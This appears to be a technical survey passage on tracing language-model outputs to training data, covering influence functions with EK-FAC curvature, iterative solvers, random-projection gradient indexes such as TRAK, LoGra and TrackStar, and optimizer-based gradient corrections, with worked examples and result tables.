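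A test with translated queries relies less on readers' judgements of relevance. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences that most influenced each of two English queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the influence scores. In the smallest model, the English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries. The influence increased with model size, as one would expect if larger models represent meaning in a way that is shared across languages.

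The examples of increasing abstraction call for some caution. When choosing sequences to display, Grosse and colleagues excluded those whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens. Such sequences often looked irrelevant, and the researchers could not tell whether their influence was real or an error in the calculation. Many of the completions also came from an AI assistant larger than any of the four models. A small model may assign very low probability to some words in such a completion, and the resulting large gradients could favour training sequences that contain the same words. This might account for part of the apparent difference between small and large models.

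Even in the large models, a training sequence had substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For a query that asks who the first US president was, a sentence that names George Washington before describing his office should have little influence. This is another reason a passage can state a fact without being a proponent of it.

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, each score is a sum of the layers' contributions. In the largest model, influence was on average spread almost evenly across the layers, with the more abstract connections concentrated in the middle ones. Methods that save time by using only the last layer, as Pruthi and colleagues did in their mislabelling test, would miss much of this influence.

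### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to test whether models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers they have seen. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and sampled 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from across the pretraining run. Fitting the curvature used 100,000 documents and involved more than 300 billion numbers, but the document gradients still took more computation.

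Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. Half of the factual answers were correct. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one, and the slope of a line for both. Ruis and colleagues chose reasoning tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time, and they computed influence on the full solution, including the intermediate steps.

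They then searched each question's 500 most influential documents for its answer. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% for the larger model, whose questions were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even though they also counted answers whose steps appeared in separate documents.

The documents that ranked highly for reasoning questions often explained a method. The top 100 included a document showing how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one question also tended to predict its influence on another question of the same type with different numbers. This was mostly not the case for factual questions. Similar wording is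 unlikely to explain the correlation, because it was mostly absent for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Similar formatting of the steps seemed to account for some of it.

Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models generalise from procedures instead of retrieving solutions. However, the answers may have been missing from the sample, since a particular sum is less likely to appear in 2.5 billion tokens than the height of Mount Everest. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a keyword search found documents with the answers to individual steps, and none of these documents ranked in the top 500. But the search found a complete answer for only one question, and for slopes and equations it found answers to just three steps in total. The claim that the models did not rely on available answers is therefore much better supported for arithmetic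 than for the other tasks.

Individual documents also had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers, relative to the information in the completion. This fits the idea that the models draw on many documents when they reason. For the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents held a slightly greater share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, which is evidence against it. Ruis and colleagues thought this might be noise, because the top document for the most extreme query was unrelated to the query.

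The results on code are also hard to turn into advice about training data. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the reasoning rankings about ten times as often as expected by chance, and documents from other code sources appeared about twice as often as expected. Patterns were similar at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents with the most harmful estimated influence.

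### Tracing a fine-tuned model back to its pretraining data

Command R's answers came from versions of the models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, while the document gradients came from the pretrained versions. To combine them, Ruis and colleagues ignored the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, included it by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to their pretrained values. Their score applies a separate inverse curvature for each stage:

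∇L(q, θ_f)ᵀ (G_f + λ_f I)⁻¹ (G_p + λ_p I)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ_p)

Here p marks the pretrained model and f the fine-tuned one. The pretraining curvature estimates how a document z moved the pretrained parameters, and the fine-tuning curvature estimates how much of that movement remained after fine-tuning. In two pairs of models, the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned parameters was at most 8% of the size of the pretrained parameters, so the assumption seems reasonable, at least for those models.

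On a fact-tracing test with the fine-tuned model BLOOMZ-560m, the two-stage score found sentences stating the fact being traced more reliably than both the single-stage score and BM25, but only with very light damping (10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸). At 10⁻⁴, both influence scores performed much like a dot product of gradients. Even the best results were far from perfect.

Bao and colleagues also asked dolly-v2-3b, a 3-billion-parameter model, where fortune cookies came from, and its answer was China. The most influential Wikipedia article they found for this answer explains that fortune cookies are not a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie from nineteenth-century Kyoto. They had first narrowed the candidates to articles similar in meaning to the query, so the article's relevance is not surprising. But the example shows why a developer should read a proponent before treating it as support for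 an answer.

### How accurate EK-FAC is

The most direct evidence that the curvature correction helps comes from removing documents and training again. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia text and ranked the training documents by their influence on 50 validation examples. They then removed the top documents and repeated the fine-tuning with five random seeds. Removing 300 random documents left the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, at 22.15. Removing the top 300 by gradient dot product raised it to 22.45. Removing the top 300 by EK-FAC, which includes the curvature correction, raised it to 23.05, three times the increase over random removal. Predicting the effect of removing a group of documents from a short fine-tuning run is easier than predicting the effect of individual passages on pretraining.

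Bao and colleagues compared more methods and reported their running times. They trained a very small language model, with about 1.6 million parameters in its MLP and attention layers, and scored 500 training examples for each of ten queries. Their reference method was conjugate gradients, an iterative solver that makes no assumptions about the structure of the curvature. The correlations below are rank correlations with the conjugate-gradient scores.

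| Method | Correlation | Setup time | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | reference | none | 914 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.612 | 1.17 hours | 3.6 seconds |
| EK-FAC, MLP layers only | 0.523 | 1.14 hours | 2.6 seconds |
| LiSSA | 0.518 | none | 1.25 hours |
| Gradient dot product | 0.219 | none | 5.8 seconds |
| Arnoldi iteration | 0.071 | 3.35 hours | 235 seconds |
| TRAK | 0.013 | 18.6 hours | 0.05 seconds |

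EK-FAC came closest to the reference, and the time it saves would make up for its setup time by the fifth query. Leaving out the attention layers, as Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. did, lowered the correlation from 0.612 to 0.523, a noticeable drop given that attention made up only a quarter of the parameters.

The choice of reference affects how much one can conclude about the other methods. LiSSA and conjugate gradients approximate the same quantity and should agree if both run for long enough, so LiSSA's correlation of 0.518 means that at least one of them had not converged. TRAK's result is even harder to interpret because TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and is designed to predict the results of retraining. It can do that well and still disagree with an influence calculation on one model. The table is good evidence that EK-FAC approximates the influence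 formula with little compute, but weak evidence about which method best predicts retraining.

### Using EK-FAC to start an iterative solver

EK-FAC's structural assumptions put a limit on its accuracy that more computation cannot remove. LiSSA has no such limit but may need thousands of iterations. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combined the two in a method they named ASTRA. It starts from EK-FAC's answer and repeatedly corrects it:

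x ← x + α (E + λI)⁻¹ [v − (G + λI)x]

Here v is the query gradient, E is the EK-FAC approximation, G is the curvature measured on a small random batch, and α is a step size. The bracketed term is the remaining error, which is zero on average when x is correct. Multiplying this error by the inverse of E, called preconditioning, allows large steps along flat directions and small steps along steep ones.

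For example, EK-FAC might estimate a curvature of 0.02 in a flat direction where the true curvature is 0.01. With v = 1 and no damping, the correct answer is 100, but EK-FAC gives 50. With a step size of 1, the first three corrections raise this to 75, 87.5 and 93.75. LiSSA reached only about 64 after 100 steps in the earlier example with the same curvature. Noise in real batches requires smaller steps, but ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

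Wang and colleagues then used the linear datamodeling score to test whether the more accurate answers predicted the results of retraining better. ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost every setting and often scored around 0.5. The largest gain was on ResNet-9, an image classifier, where ASTRA scored 0.6 after averaging over several trained models, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. That gain is a poor guide to what language models would gain, because EK-FAC has to make extra assumptions for convolution layers, which Transformer language models do not normally have, and because nobody is likely to pretrain several large models just to average their influence scores. The only language model in the tests was a fine-tuned GPT-2.

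Stopping a LiSSA-style solver after J iterations suppresses the flat directions about as much as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping, so Wang and colleagues also measured how much those directions matter. On two image datasets, scores computed from only the high-curvature directions predicted the results of retraining considerably less well. This fits Arnoldi iteration's poor result in the comparison above, where it did worse than ignoring curvature altogether. The finding also suggests that the fairly heavy damping in the 52-billion-parameter study may have reduced accuracy somewhat.

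Schioppa and colleagues had found that more accurate Hessian products did not help to identify mislabelled examples. The two findings are compatible if a rough score is enough to spot a wrong label, while predicting a retrained model's output depends on adding up many small effects correctly.

The solver adds little computation for a single query. With batches of 1,000 passages, 200 iterations would process 200,000 passages, compared with 365 million in the C4 corpus. But one pass over the corpus can serve hundreds of queries, while the solver has to run separately for each. For 300 queries, it would process 60 million passages. Each curvature product takes about as much computation as two gradients, so the corrections would add roughly a third to the computation needed for the search.

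## Random projection and the reusable gradient index

Even with a better solver for the inverse Hessian, attribution still requires another large computation, a gradient for every training passage. Grosse and colleagues needed another pass over the data for each new batch of queries. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) estimate in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that such a pass takes about as much computation as training the model once on the same data, which often costs more than a million dollars at pretraining scale.

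In 2023 and 2024, researchers began to compute each training gradient once, compress it to a tiny fraction of its size, and save it in a gradient index. For each new query, they only have to compute its gradient, compress it in the same way, and take its dot product with every entry in the index. They can reuse the index because the compression does not depend on the query. If developers train the model further, they have to rebuild the index because the gradients change with the model's parameters.

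### Why random projection preserves dot products

Multiplying a gradient g with p entries by a random k × p matrix Π compresses it to k numbers. Each number is a sum of all p entries, weighted by the random numbers in one row of Π.

For example, the gradients (2, 1) and (1, 3) have a dot product of 5. The row (1, 1) maps them to 3 and 4, whose product is 12. The row (1, −1) maps them to 1 and −2, whose product is −2. The average of 12 and −2 is 5, which matches the true dot product. The cross terms, 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, are added to the dot product in the first row and subtracted from it in the second, so they cancel in the average.

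With random rows they cancel only approximately. If the entries of Π are independent, with mean zero and variance 1/k, the projected dot product is correct on average:

E[(Πg) · (Πg′)] = g · g′

If the entries also follow a normal distribution, the variance of the error is

(‖g‖²‖g′‖² + (g · g′)²) / k

For two unrelated gradients of length one, the typical error is therefore 1/√k, or about 0.016 for k = 4,096 and 0.004 for k = 65,536. This error does not depend on the number of parameters p. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, preserving the distances between n vectors to within a fraction ε requires k to grow only in proportion to log(n)/ε². Going from a thousand passages to 365 million multiplies the required k by slightly less than three.

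Small errors still matter in a search of this size. Among 365 million unrelated passages, the largest errors would be about six times the typical one, or roughly 0.02 when each projected gradient has 65,536 numbers. A passage whose true similarity to the query is below that could be hard to distinguish from an unrelated one.

### How TRAK scores examples

*TRAK* (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) treats a trained network as a logistic regression whose inputs are the examples' projected gradients. It then applies a good existing formula for the effect of deleting one example from such a regression.

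The approximation depends on how one measures the model's output. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, TRAK uses the margin

f = log(p / (1 − p))

which is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 2.2 when p is 0.9. The usual loss, −log p, equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is exactly the loss of a logistic regression with output f. If f changes roughly linearly with the parameters near their trained values, the rest of the analogy follows. The algorithm has five steps:

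1. Compute the gradient of the margin for each training example z and project it to k numbers, φ(z).
2. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix Φ and compute ΦᵀΦ, a k × k estimate of the curvature.
3. Score each example for the query q as φ(q)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z)(1 − p_z), where p_z is the probability of the correct answer for z.
4. Combine the results from several models trained on random subsets of the data.
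5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, which sets the smallest ones to exactly zero.

TRAK estimates the curvature from the projected gradients, so it does not need EK-FAC's assumption that layers are independent. With k = 4,000, the curvature matrix has 16 million entries, which is small enough to invert directly. The factor 1 − p_z converts the training example's margin gradient back into a loss gradient, apart from its sign. The query keeps its margin gradient, which need not shrink as the model becomes confident. For language models, TRAK sums the margins of individual tokens but applies a single averaged factor to each passage. This averaging contributed to TRAK's collapse when Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million sentences.

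On image classifiers and a fine-tuned BERT language model, TRAK's linear datamodeling scores (LDS) were comparable to those of datamodels, which fit attribution scores directly to the outputs of thousands of retrained models. TRAK used less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Its averaging step can also use several checkpoints from each training run, which reduces the number of runs needed. On one image dataset, 100 checkpoints from five runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 independent runs. But even five runs are too many for most pretrained language models, so later methods compute their scores from a single model.

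### Projection and the inverse curvature

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma covers distances and dot products, but an influence score also contains the inverse of a curvature matrix, and projection changes that matrix before it is inverted. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) shows that without damping, a projection preserves every score only if its output dimension k is at least the number of directions with non-zero curvature. In a large network, that number is typically close to the number of training examples, so for C4 each compressed gradient would need hundreds of millions of entries. With a smaller k, the relative error has no bound that holds for all pairs of gradients.

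Damping makes much smaller projections possible. The required k is then proportional to d/ε², where d is the effective dimension:

d = Σⱼ cⱼ / (cⱼ + λ)

Here cⱼ is the curvature in direction j and λ is the damping. Suppose 100 directions have a curvature of 10 and 10,000 have a curvature of 0.001, with damping of 0.1. Each steep direction adds 0.99 to the sum and each flat one adds 0.0099, for an effective dimension of 198 instead of 10,100. Each flat direction adds little because its divisor is mostly damping, so a projection can badly distort the curvature in the flat directions without changing the score much.

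Part of a query gradient may also lie outside the span of the training gradients. This part doesn't affect the exact score, but projection mixes it with the rest, which adds an error proportional to 1/√k.

Hu and colleagues tested their theory on three small image models with 5,000 training examples each. A projection dimension 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough to approach the best LDS. Stronger damping kept the projected scores closer to the unprojected ones, but the best LDS usually came from an intermediate amount. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' evidence that flat directions help predict retraining. A heavily damped score is easier to compress partly because it contains less information. The interaction between projection and damping may explain why TRAK, which uses no damping, does not always become more accurate as k increases.

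### Projecting from both sides

TRAK's random matrix needs a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters and k = 4,000, Choe and colleagues put its size at 128 terabytes. Two-sided projection avoids this by using the fact that the gradient of a linear layer is itself a matrix. It multiplies that matrix by a small random matrix on each side:

Π₁ ∇W Π₂ᵀ

In Chang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, the gradient of an MLP weight matrix can be 4,096 by 16,384. If Π₁ is 64 by 4,096 and Π₂ is 64 by 16,384, the projected gradient is a 64 by 64 matrix with 4,096 entries. Each entry is a weighted sum of all 67.1 million gradient entries, as in an ordinary projection, but each weight is the product of one number from Π₁ and one from Π₂. These products still average to zero, so the cross terms cancel on average.

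| | One-sided projection | Two-sided projection |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers needed | 275 billion | 1.31 million |
| Memory for them at four bytes each | 1.1 terabytes | 5.2 megabytes |
| Multiplications for a 512-token passage | 275 billion | 673 million |
| Numbers kept per passage | 4,096 | 4,096 |

The multiplication count in the last column depends on a further shortcut. Each token's gradient is the product g aᵀ of the layer's output gradient and its input, so

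Π₁ (g aᵀ) Π₂ᵀ = (Π₁g)(Π₂a)ᵀ

One can compress the two vectors first, multiply the short versions together, and add up the results over tokens, without ever holding the full gradient in memory. Pruthi and colleagues described this two-sided projection in the TracIn paper, and Choe and colleagues developed it into LoGra, a method for large language models.

Two-sided projection is less accurate than one-sided projection to the same number of values, because the same few random numbers appear in many of the projection weights. The effect is largest for a gradient from a single token. Its squared length after projection is the product of two estimates, each based on only 64 random sums, and the typical error is about 25%. A one-sided projection to 4,096 numbers would have an error of about 2%. The errors of the many tokens in a passage partly average out, so the loss of accuracy is probably smaller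 in practice. In the worst-case guarantees that Hu and colleagues derive, halving the error requires 16 times as many stored numbers with two-sided projection and four times as many with one-sided projection.

*GraSS* (2025) reduces this reuse of random numbers. Its version for linear layers keeps only some entries of each vector, multiplies the shortened vectors together, and applies a single sparse random projection to the result, without building the full gradient.

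### LoGra's accuracy and speed

LoGra needs little new code. It adds a small side path to each linear layer, which compresses the input with Π₂, multiplies it by a matrix of zeros (64 by 64 in the example above), and expands the result with the transpose of Π₁. Because of the zeros, the side path does not change the model's output. The gradient with respect to the zero matrix is (Π₁g)(Π₂a)ᵀ, so ordinary training software computes the projected gradient automatically.

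Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on two image classifiers and GPT-2, using up to 1,800 retrained models. They measured the LDS and how much a model's output changed after they removed the top-ranked examples and retrained. LoGra did slightly worse than EK-FAC and noticeably better than TRAK, gradient dot products and a comparison of internal representations. The GPT-2 test did not include TRAK.

They also tried replacing the random matrices with the directions of greatest curvature, estimated by K-FAC. This improved results for both image classifiers but not for GPT-2, possibly because their version of K-FAC did not account for a Transformer applying the same weights to every token. They therefore used random matrices for the larger language models.

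The speed test used Llama3-8B-Instruct, a billion tokens of web text and one A100 GPU. EK-FAC has two setup speeds, one for fitting the curvature and one for correcting its eigenvalues.

| Method | Queries per batch | Setup or indexing (tokens per second) | Scoring (passage–query pairs per second) | Memory while scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 4 | 1,740 and 419 | 12.2 | 75 GB |
| LoGra | 4 | 3,430 | 1,600 | 14 GB |
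| LoGra | 256 | 4,696 | 79,004 | 15 GB |

Choe and colleagues describe this as a speedup of up to 6,500 times, which is the ratio of the last row to the first. That ratio leaves out the time LoGra spends building its index. At the speeds in the table, indexing the billion tokens takes about 59 hours, and scoring 256 queries takes less than two more hours. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would take 11,300 hours for the same queries, so the speedup is about 185 times for the first batch and grows with each later batch. The EK-FAC run also handled only four queries at a time. The gap would probably have been much smaller with the compressed query gradients that let Grosse and colleagues process hundreds of queries at once. EK-FAC would still have to recompute the training gradients whenever new queries arrived, while LoGra could reuse its 3.5-terabyte index.

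The passages LoGra retrieved for Llama 3 often resembled the model's output. For an answer about a product for manipulating dreams, the top passage was a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. The passages retrieved for Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, more often looked unrelated to its output. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model's incoherent answers may have produced uninformative gradients, or that the billion-token sample lacked relevant text. Without retraining, it is hard to tell whether these explanations are right or the scores are wrong.

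### How many dimensions are enough

Chang and colleagues' TrackStar also uses two-sided projection, but it compresses several layers together. It groups the 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model into eight blocks of four. Within each block, it joins the attention gradients into one matrix and the MLP gradients into another, then projects each matrix to 64 by 64. This gives 16 matrices of 4,096 numbers each, or 65,536 numbers per passage. They cover all the model's parameters except the token embeddings, with about one stored number per 122,000 parameters.

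To check whether a projection dimension of 65,536 was enough, Chang and colleagues repeated their fact-tracing test with smaller projections for models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Mean reciprocal rank and the tail-patch score both improved as the dimension increased. The improvement had begun to level off near 65,536 for the two smaller models, but not for the largest. Chang and colleagues stopped there because of memory limits, as the index for C4 already took up 87 terabytes. The published results for the 8-billion-parameter model therefore probably understate how well attribution from its gradients could work.

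The error formula for random projection does not depend on the number of parameters, so it cannot by itself explain why the larger model needs more dimensions. The reason may be that larger models store more distinct facts, whose gradients point in more separate directions. Chang and colleagues note that facts about many entities are hard to compress, and they expect that other tasks may need fewer dimensions.

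In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) also found that accuracy improved with dimension when they tested GPT-2 against retrained models. Their largest projection kept one number for every 64 weights in a layer, a far higher proportion than TrackStar's, and the trend suggested that still larger projections would help. They made large projections practical by storing each projected gradient in a compact low-rank form. For a fixed amount of storage, a larger projection with cruder compression gave better scores than a smaller projection stored more precisely.

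## Correcting gradients with the optimizer's second moments

The dot product of two gradients, which random projection approximately preserves, can be misleading for two reasons. TracIn's derivation assumes that each training step moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient, but Adam and Adafactor, which developers commonly use to train language models, rescale each parameter's step separately. A few parameters with unusually large gradients can also contribute most of the dot product and hide the contributions of the others. Chang and colleagues address both problems in TrackStar by dividing each entry of a gradient by its typical size, which the optimizer has already estimated during training.

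### What the optimizer stores

Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter. The first moment, m, averages recent gradients, and the second moment, V, averages their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

V ← β₂V + (1 − β₂)g²

Here g is the gradient of the current batch, and the squaring applies to each entry separately. The constants β₁ and β₂ are typically about 0.9 and 0.999. Adam then updates the parameters:

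θ ← θ − η m/√V

This leaves out a tiny constant in the denominator and a correction for the averages starting at zero. AdamW, a common variant, also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

The square root of V is roughly the usual size of a parameter's gradient. If one parameter usually has gradients of about 10 and another of about 1, their values of V are about 100 and 1. Plain gradient descent would move the first parameter ten times as far as the second, but Adam moves both about the same distance.

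Adafactor works similarly but uses less memory. For each weight matrix, it stores one average per row and one per column, and estimates each entry of V from the product of the two. A 4,096 × 16,384 matrix then needs 20,480 stored numbers instead of 67.1 million.

Developers usually save V with their checkpoints because they need it to resume training, so using it requires no extra computation on the training data. EK-FAC describes curvature in more detail but does require that computation. Stored in full, V has one entry per parameter, and applying it takes one division per gradient entry.

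### Two reasons to divide by √V

One reason to use V is that it describes the training step more accurately. Suppose the finished model takes one more step on a passage z. Ignoring momentum, the parameters move by −η∇L(z)/√V, so the query's loss falls by about

η ∇L(q) · (∇L(z)/√V)

The correction divides only the training gradient, because the query gradient describes how the query's loss changes with the parameters, which does not depend on the optimizer.

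The other reason is that V approximates the curvature. Each diagonal entry of the Gauss-Newton matrix is the average squared gradient for one parameter, which is roughly what V contains. If one ignores every entry off the diagonal, the inverse is simply 1/V, and the influence formula becomes

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) ≈ Σᵢ ∇L(q)ᵢ ∇L(z)ᵢ / Vᵢ = (∇L(q)/√V) · (∇L(z)/√V)

TrackStar uses this form, dividing both gradients by √V. Chang and colleagues give both reasons for the correction, but the training-step argument supports only one of the two divisions.

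The difference can be large. Take two parameters with V = (100, 1), a training gradient of (10, 1) and a query gradient of (10, −1). The table shows how far the training example moves each parameter under each formula, ignoring the learning rate, and the resulting score.

| Correction | Movement of parameter 1 | Movement of parameter 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 10 × 10 − 1 × 1 = 99 |
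| Training gradient divided by √V | 1 | 1 | 10 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 9 |
| Both gradients divided by √V | 0.1 | 1 | 10 × 0.1 − 1 × 1 = 0 |

The uncorrected score comes almost entirely from parameter 1. The two-sided score divides each gradient entry by its usual size, which makes parameter 1's positive contribution exactly cancel parameter 2's negative one, so the score is zero. Choosing between one-sided and two-sided correction can also reverse a score's sign. With a query gradient of (5, −1), the one-sided score is 4 and the two-sided score is −0.5, so the same passage looks helpful under the one-sided formula and harmful under the two-sided formula.

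The one-sided formula describes a single training step, and the two-sided formula estimates the effect once training has converged. Suppose the passage keeps a little extra weight at every step and training continues. Parameter 1 has a curvature of 100, so as it moves, the other training examples push it back 100 times as strongly per unit of movement as they would parameter 2. It settles after moving 10/100 = 0.1. The optimizer's rescaling affects how quickly it gets there but not where it stops, so only the curvature matters at convergence. Pretraining stops somewhere between one step and convergence, so neither formula describes it exactly.

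V is also a rough estimate of the Gauss-Newton diagonal, because the optimizer averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them, while the Gauss-Newton calculation squares each example's gradient before averaging. Suppose parameter A has a gradient of 1 on every sequence, while parameter B has a gradient of +1 or −1 at random. The average squared gradient is 1 for both. But in a batch of 1,024 sequences, the size Chang and colleagues used, B's gradients mostly cancel, so its V is about 1/1,024. The two-sided correction would give B about a thousand times as much weight as A.

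This may matter less than the example suggests, because average gradients should be small late in training. Most parameters would then probably resemble B, and dividing them all by the same wrong factor would not change the ranking. The distortion is greatest for parameters whose gradients still point consistently in one direction.

### Three versions of the correction

Akyürek and colleagues added the correction to TracIn in their fact-tracing experiments. They justified it with the training-step argument, since Adafactor had rescaled the gradients during the model's training. Removing the correction lowered mean reciprocal rank by 0.072 with pretraining checkpoints and by 0.038 with fine-tuning checkpoints. The fine-tuning result had an uncertainty of ±0.048, so it is weak evidence of a benefit.

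Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) followed the training-step argument more closely in *LESS*. They wanted to choose data for instruction tuning, the stage that trains a language model to follow requests. Given only a few examples of a particular task, they tried to find the 5% of about 270,000 candidate examples that would be most useful for it.

They began with a short warm-up run, training Llama-2-7B on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs and saving a checkpoint after each. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. At each checkpoint, they calculated the step Adam would take on each candidate, using both m and V. They measured the cosine similarity between this step and the uncorrected gradient of the task examples, then summed the similarities over the four checkpoints, weighted by learning rate.

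Training on the selected 5% gave an average score of 49.3 on three benchmarks, compared with 46.0 for a random 5% and 49.6 for the full dataset. The optimizer correction accounted for only a small part of the gain over the random 5%. In a separate comparison with a longer warm-up run, selection with Adam's steps scored 50.5 and with plain gradients 49.7, though plain gradients did slightly better on one benchmark. An approximation to Adam that saves resources by keeping only the sign of each gradient entry scored 47.8.

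Including the first moment can distort cosine similarity scores. With β₁ at 0.9, most of the averaged gradient comes from earlier batches, and this part is the same for every candidate. It can pull candidates with small gradients towards a common score, whatever their content. With a dot product, the shared part would add almost the same amount to every score and leave the ranking nearly unchanged.

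TrackStar uses a single checkpoint and no first moment, because Adafactor did not provide one. Chang and colleagues say one of their simplified versions of TrackStar corresponds to LESS, but it divides both gradients by √V, so its results are not a direct test of LESS. They found that the second-moment correction improved on normalised gradients alone by about as much as a curvature correction applied after projection did.

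### Why the correction comes before projection

Both TrackStar and LESS correct the gradients before compressing them, because V has one entry for each parameter, while each number in a projected gradient combines the entries of a very large number of parameters. For example, a projection row of (1, 1) turns the training gradient (10, 1) into 11, after which the 10 can't be divided by its usual size separately from the 1. TRAK estimates curvature only after projection, so it can rescale directions in the compressed space but not individual parameters.

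Correcting the gradients before projecting them also reduces the projection error, which grows with the gradients' lengths. In the two-parameter example, the typical error is 141/√k for the raw gradients and 2/√k after the two-sided correction, where k is the number of values kept. Parameter 2 contributes −1 to the dot product in both cases. For the error to be as small as that contribution, k must be about 20,000 without the correction but only 4 with it.

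However, the correction can increase the computation needed for two-sided projection. Dividing each gradient entry by a different number normally rules out the shortcut of compressing a layer's inputs and output gradients separately. Adafactor's row-and-column estimate is an exception, because one can rescale the output gradients by the row values and the inputs by the column values before compressing them.

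### Testing the effect of the optimizer

The LESS comparison tested influence scores indirectly, by measuring how useful the selected data was. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the scores directly in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They removed one example from a single training step, replayed the rest of the run with the same batches, and measured the change in loss on other examples. Using the same batches avoids much of the noise in ordinary retraining.

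They compared two methods of predicting this change. Both estimate how removing the example alters one step and then follow the effect through the rest of training. SGD-influence, the existing method, assumes the model was trained with plain gradient descent (SGD). The new method, AdamW-influence, tracks changes in the parameters and both moments together. It therefore accounts for the change in V when an example is removed, which dividing by a fixed √V ignores.

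The table gives the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small fully connected network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
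| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in every setting, and for the language models its correlations were mostly about twice as high. Deng and colleagues report improvements of 10% to over 300%, but percentages can exaggerate the gain when the starting value is close to zero. The largest relative gain, 500%, was on an image classifier, where the correlation rose from 0.015 to 0.090, and neither value is much use for ranking examples.

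Training the image classifiers with plain gradient descent reversed the result. In one setting, SGD-influence had a correlation of 0.808 and AdamW-influence only 0.036. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from matching the optimizer used in training, since a generally better method would have had the higher correlation with both optimizers.

The results support taking the optimizer into account, but they do not show that TrackStar's version is the right one. AdamW-influence uses the moments from every step and leaves the query gradient uncorrected, as the training-step argument requires. The comparison also does not separate the effect of V from that of momentum. Chang and colleagues tested the second-moment correction only in its two-sided form, so it is unclear whether a one-sided version would do better.

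Even with the right optimizer, errors grow as training gets longer. Each step adds a small error because the method treats the effect of removing an example as linear, and a higher learning rate makes these errors larger. In one pair of GPT-2 experiments, doubling the number of passages lengthened training from 48 steps to 96. The correlation for AdamW-influence fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at the highest learning rate, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at the lowest. Chang and colleagues trained their models for 187,000 steps, so these correlations are a poor guide to how well any such method would work on a full pretraining run.

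Short horizons were also useful for choosing data. Deng and colleagues selected examples during training by estimating their effect on the loss a few steps later. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on half of the candidate data, selecting with AdamW-influence gave a perplexity of 1.89, compared with 2.03 for SGD-influence (lower is better) and 1.96 for AdamW-influence computed over a complete earlier run. On a digit classifier, the best horizon was 5 steps at the highest learning rate and 25 at the lowest, which is consistent with approximation errors building up faster when the steps are larger.

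### Missing and outdated optimizer states

Researchers outside the company that trained a model often have only its final weights. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that can use second moments from Adam or Adafactor, but only if someone saved them. Xia and colleagues could not get the optimizer state from Llama 2's pretraining, so they used plain gradients when they tried to select data without a warm-up run. The average benchmark score was 46.2, barely better than with random selection.

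The missing optimizer state is probably not the main reason for that poor result, because plain gradients worked well after a warm-up run. Xia and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model had not adapted to the kind of text in the instruction data, or that gradients change substantially early in fine-tuning. A warm-up run provides new values of m and V, but these come from fine-tuning, and the optimizer's behaviour during pretraining cannot be recovered from them.

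The curvature argument doesn't require the original V. A researcher can instead estimate the diagonal by averaging squared gradients over a sample of text similar to the training data. Computing the gradients one passage at a time would also avoid the cancellation within batches that distorts the optimizer's V. This estimate takes extra computation, and the researcher needs to know roughly what the model was trained on. Alternatively, the researcher can skip the per-parameter correction and rely on the curvature matrix that TrackStar applies after projection.

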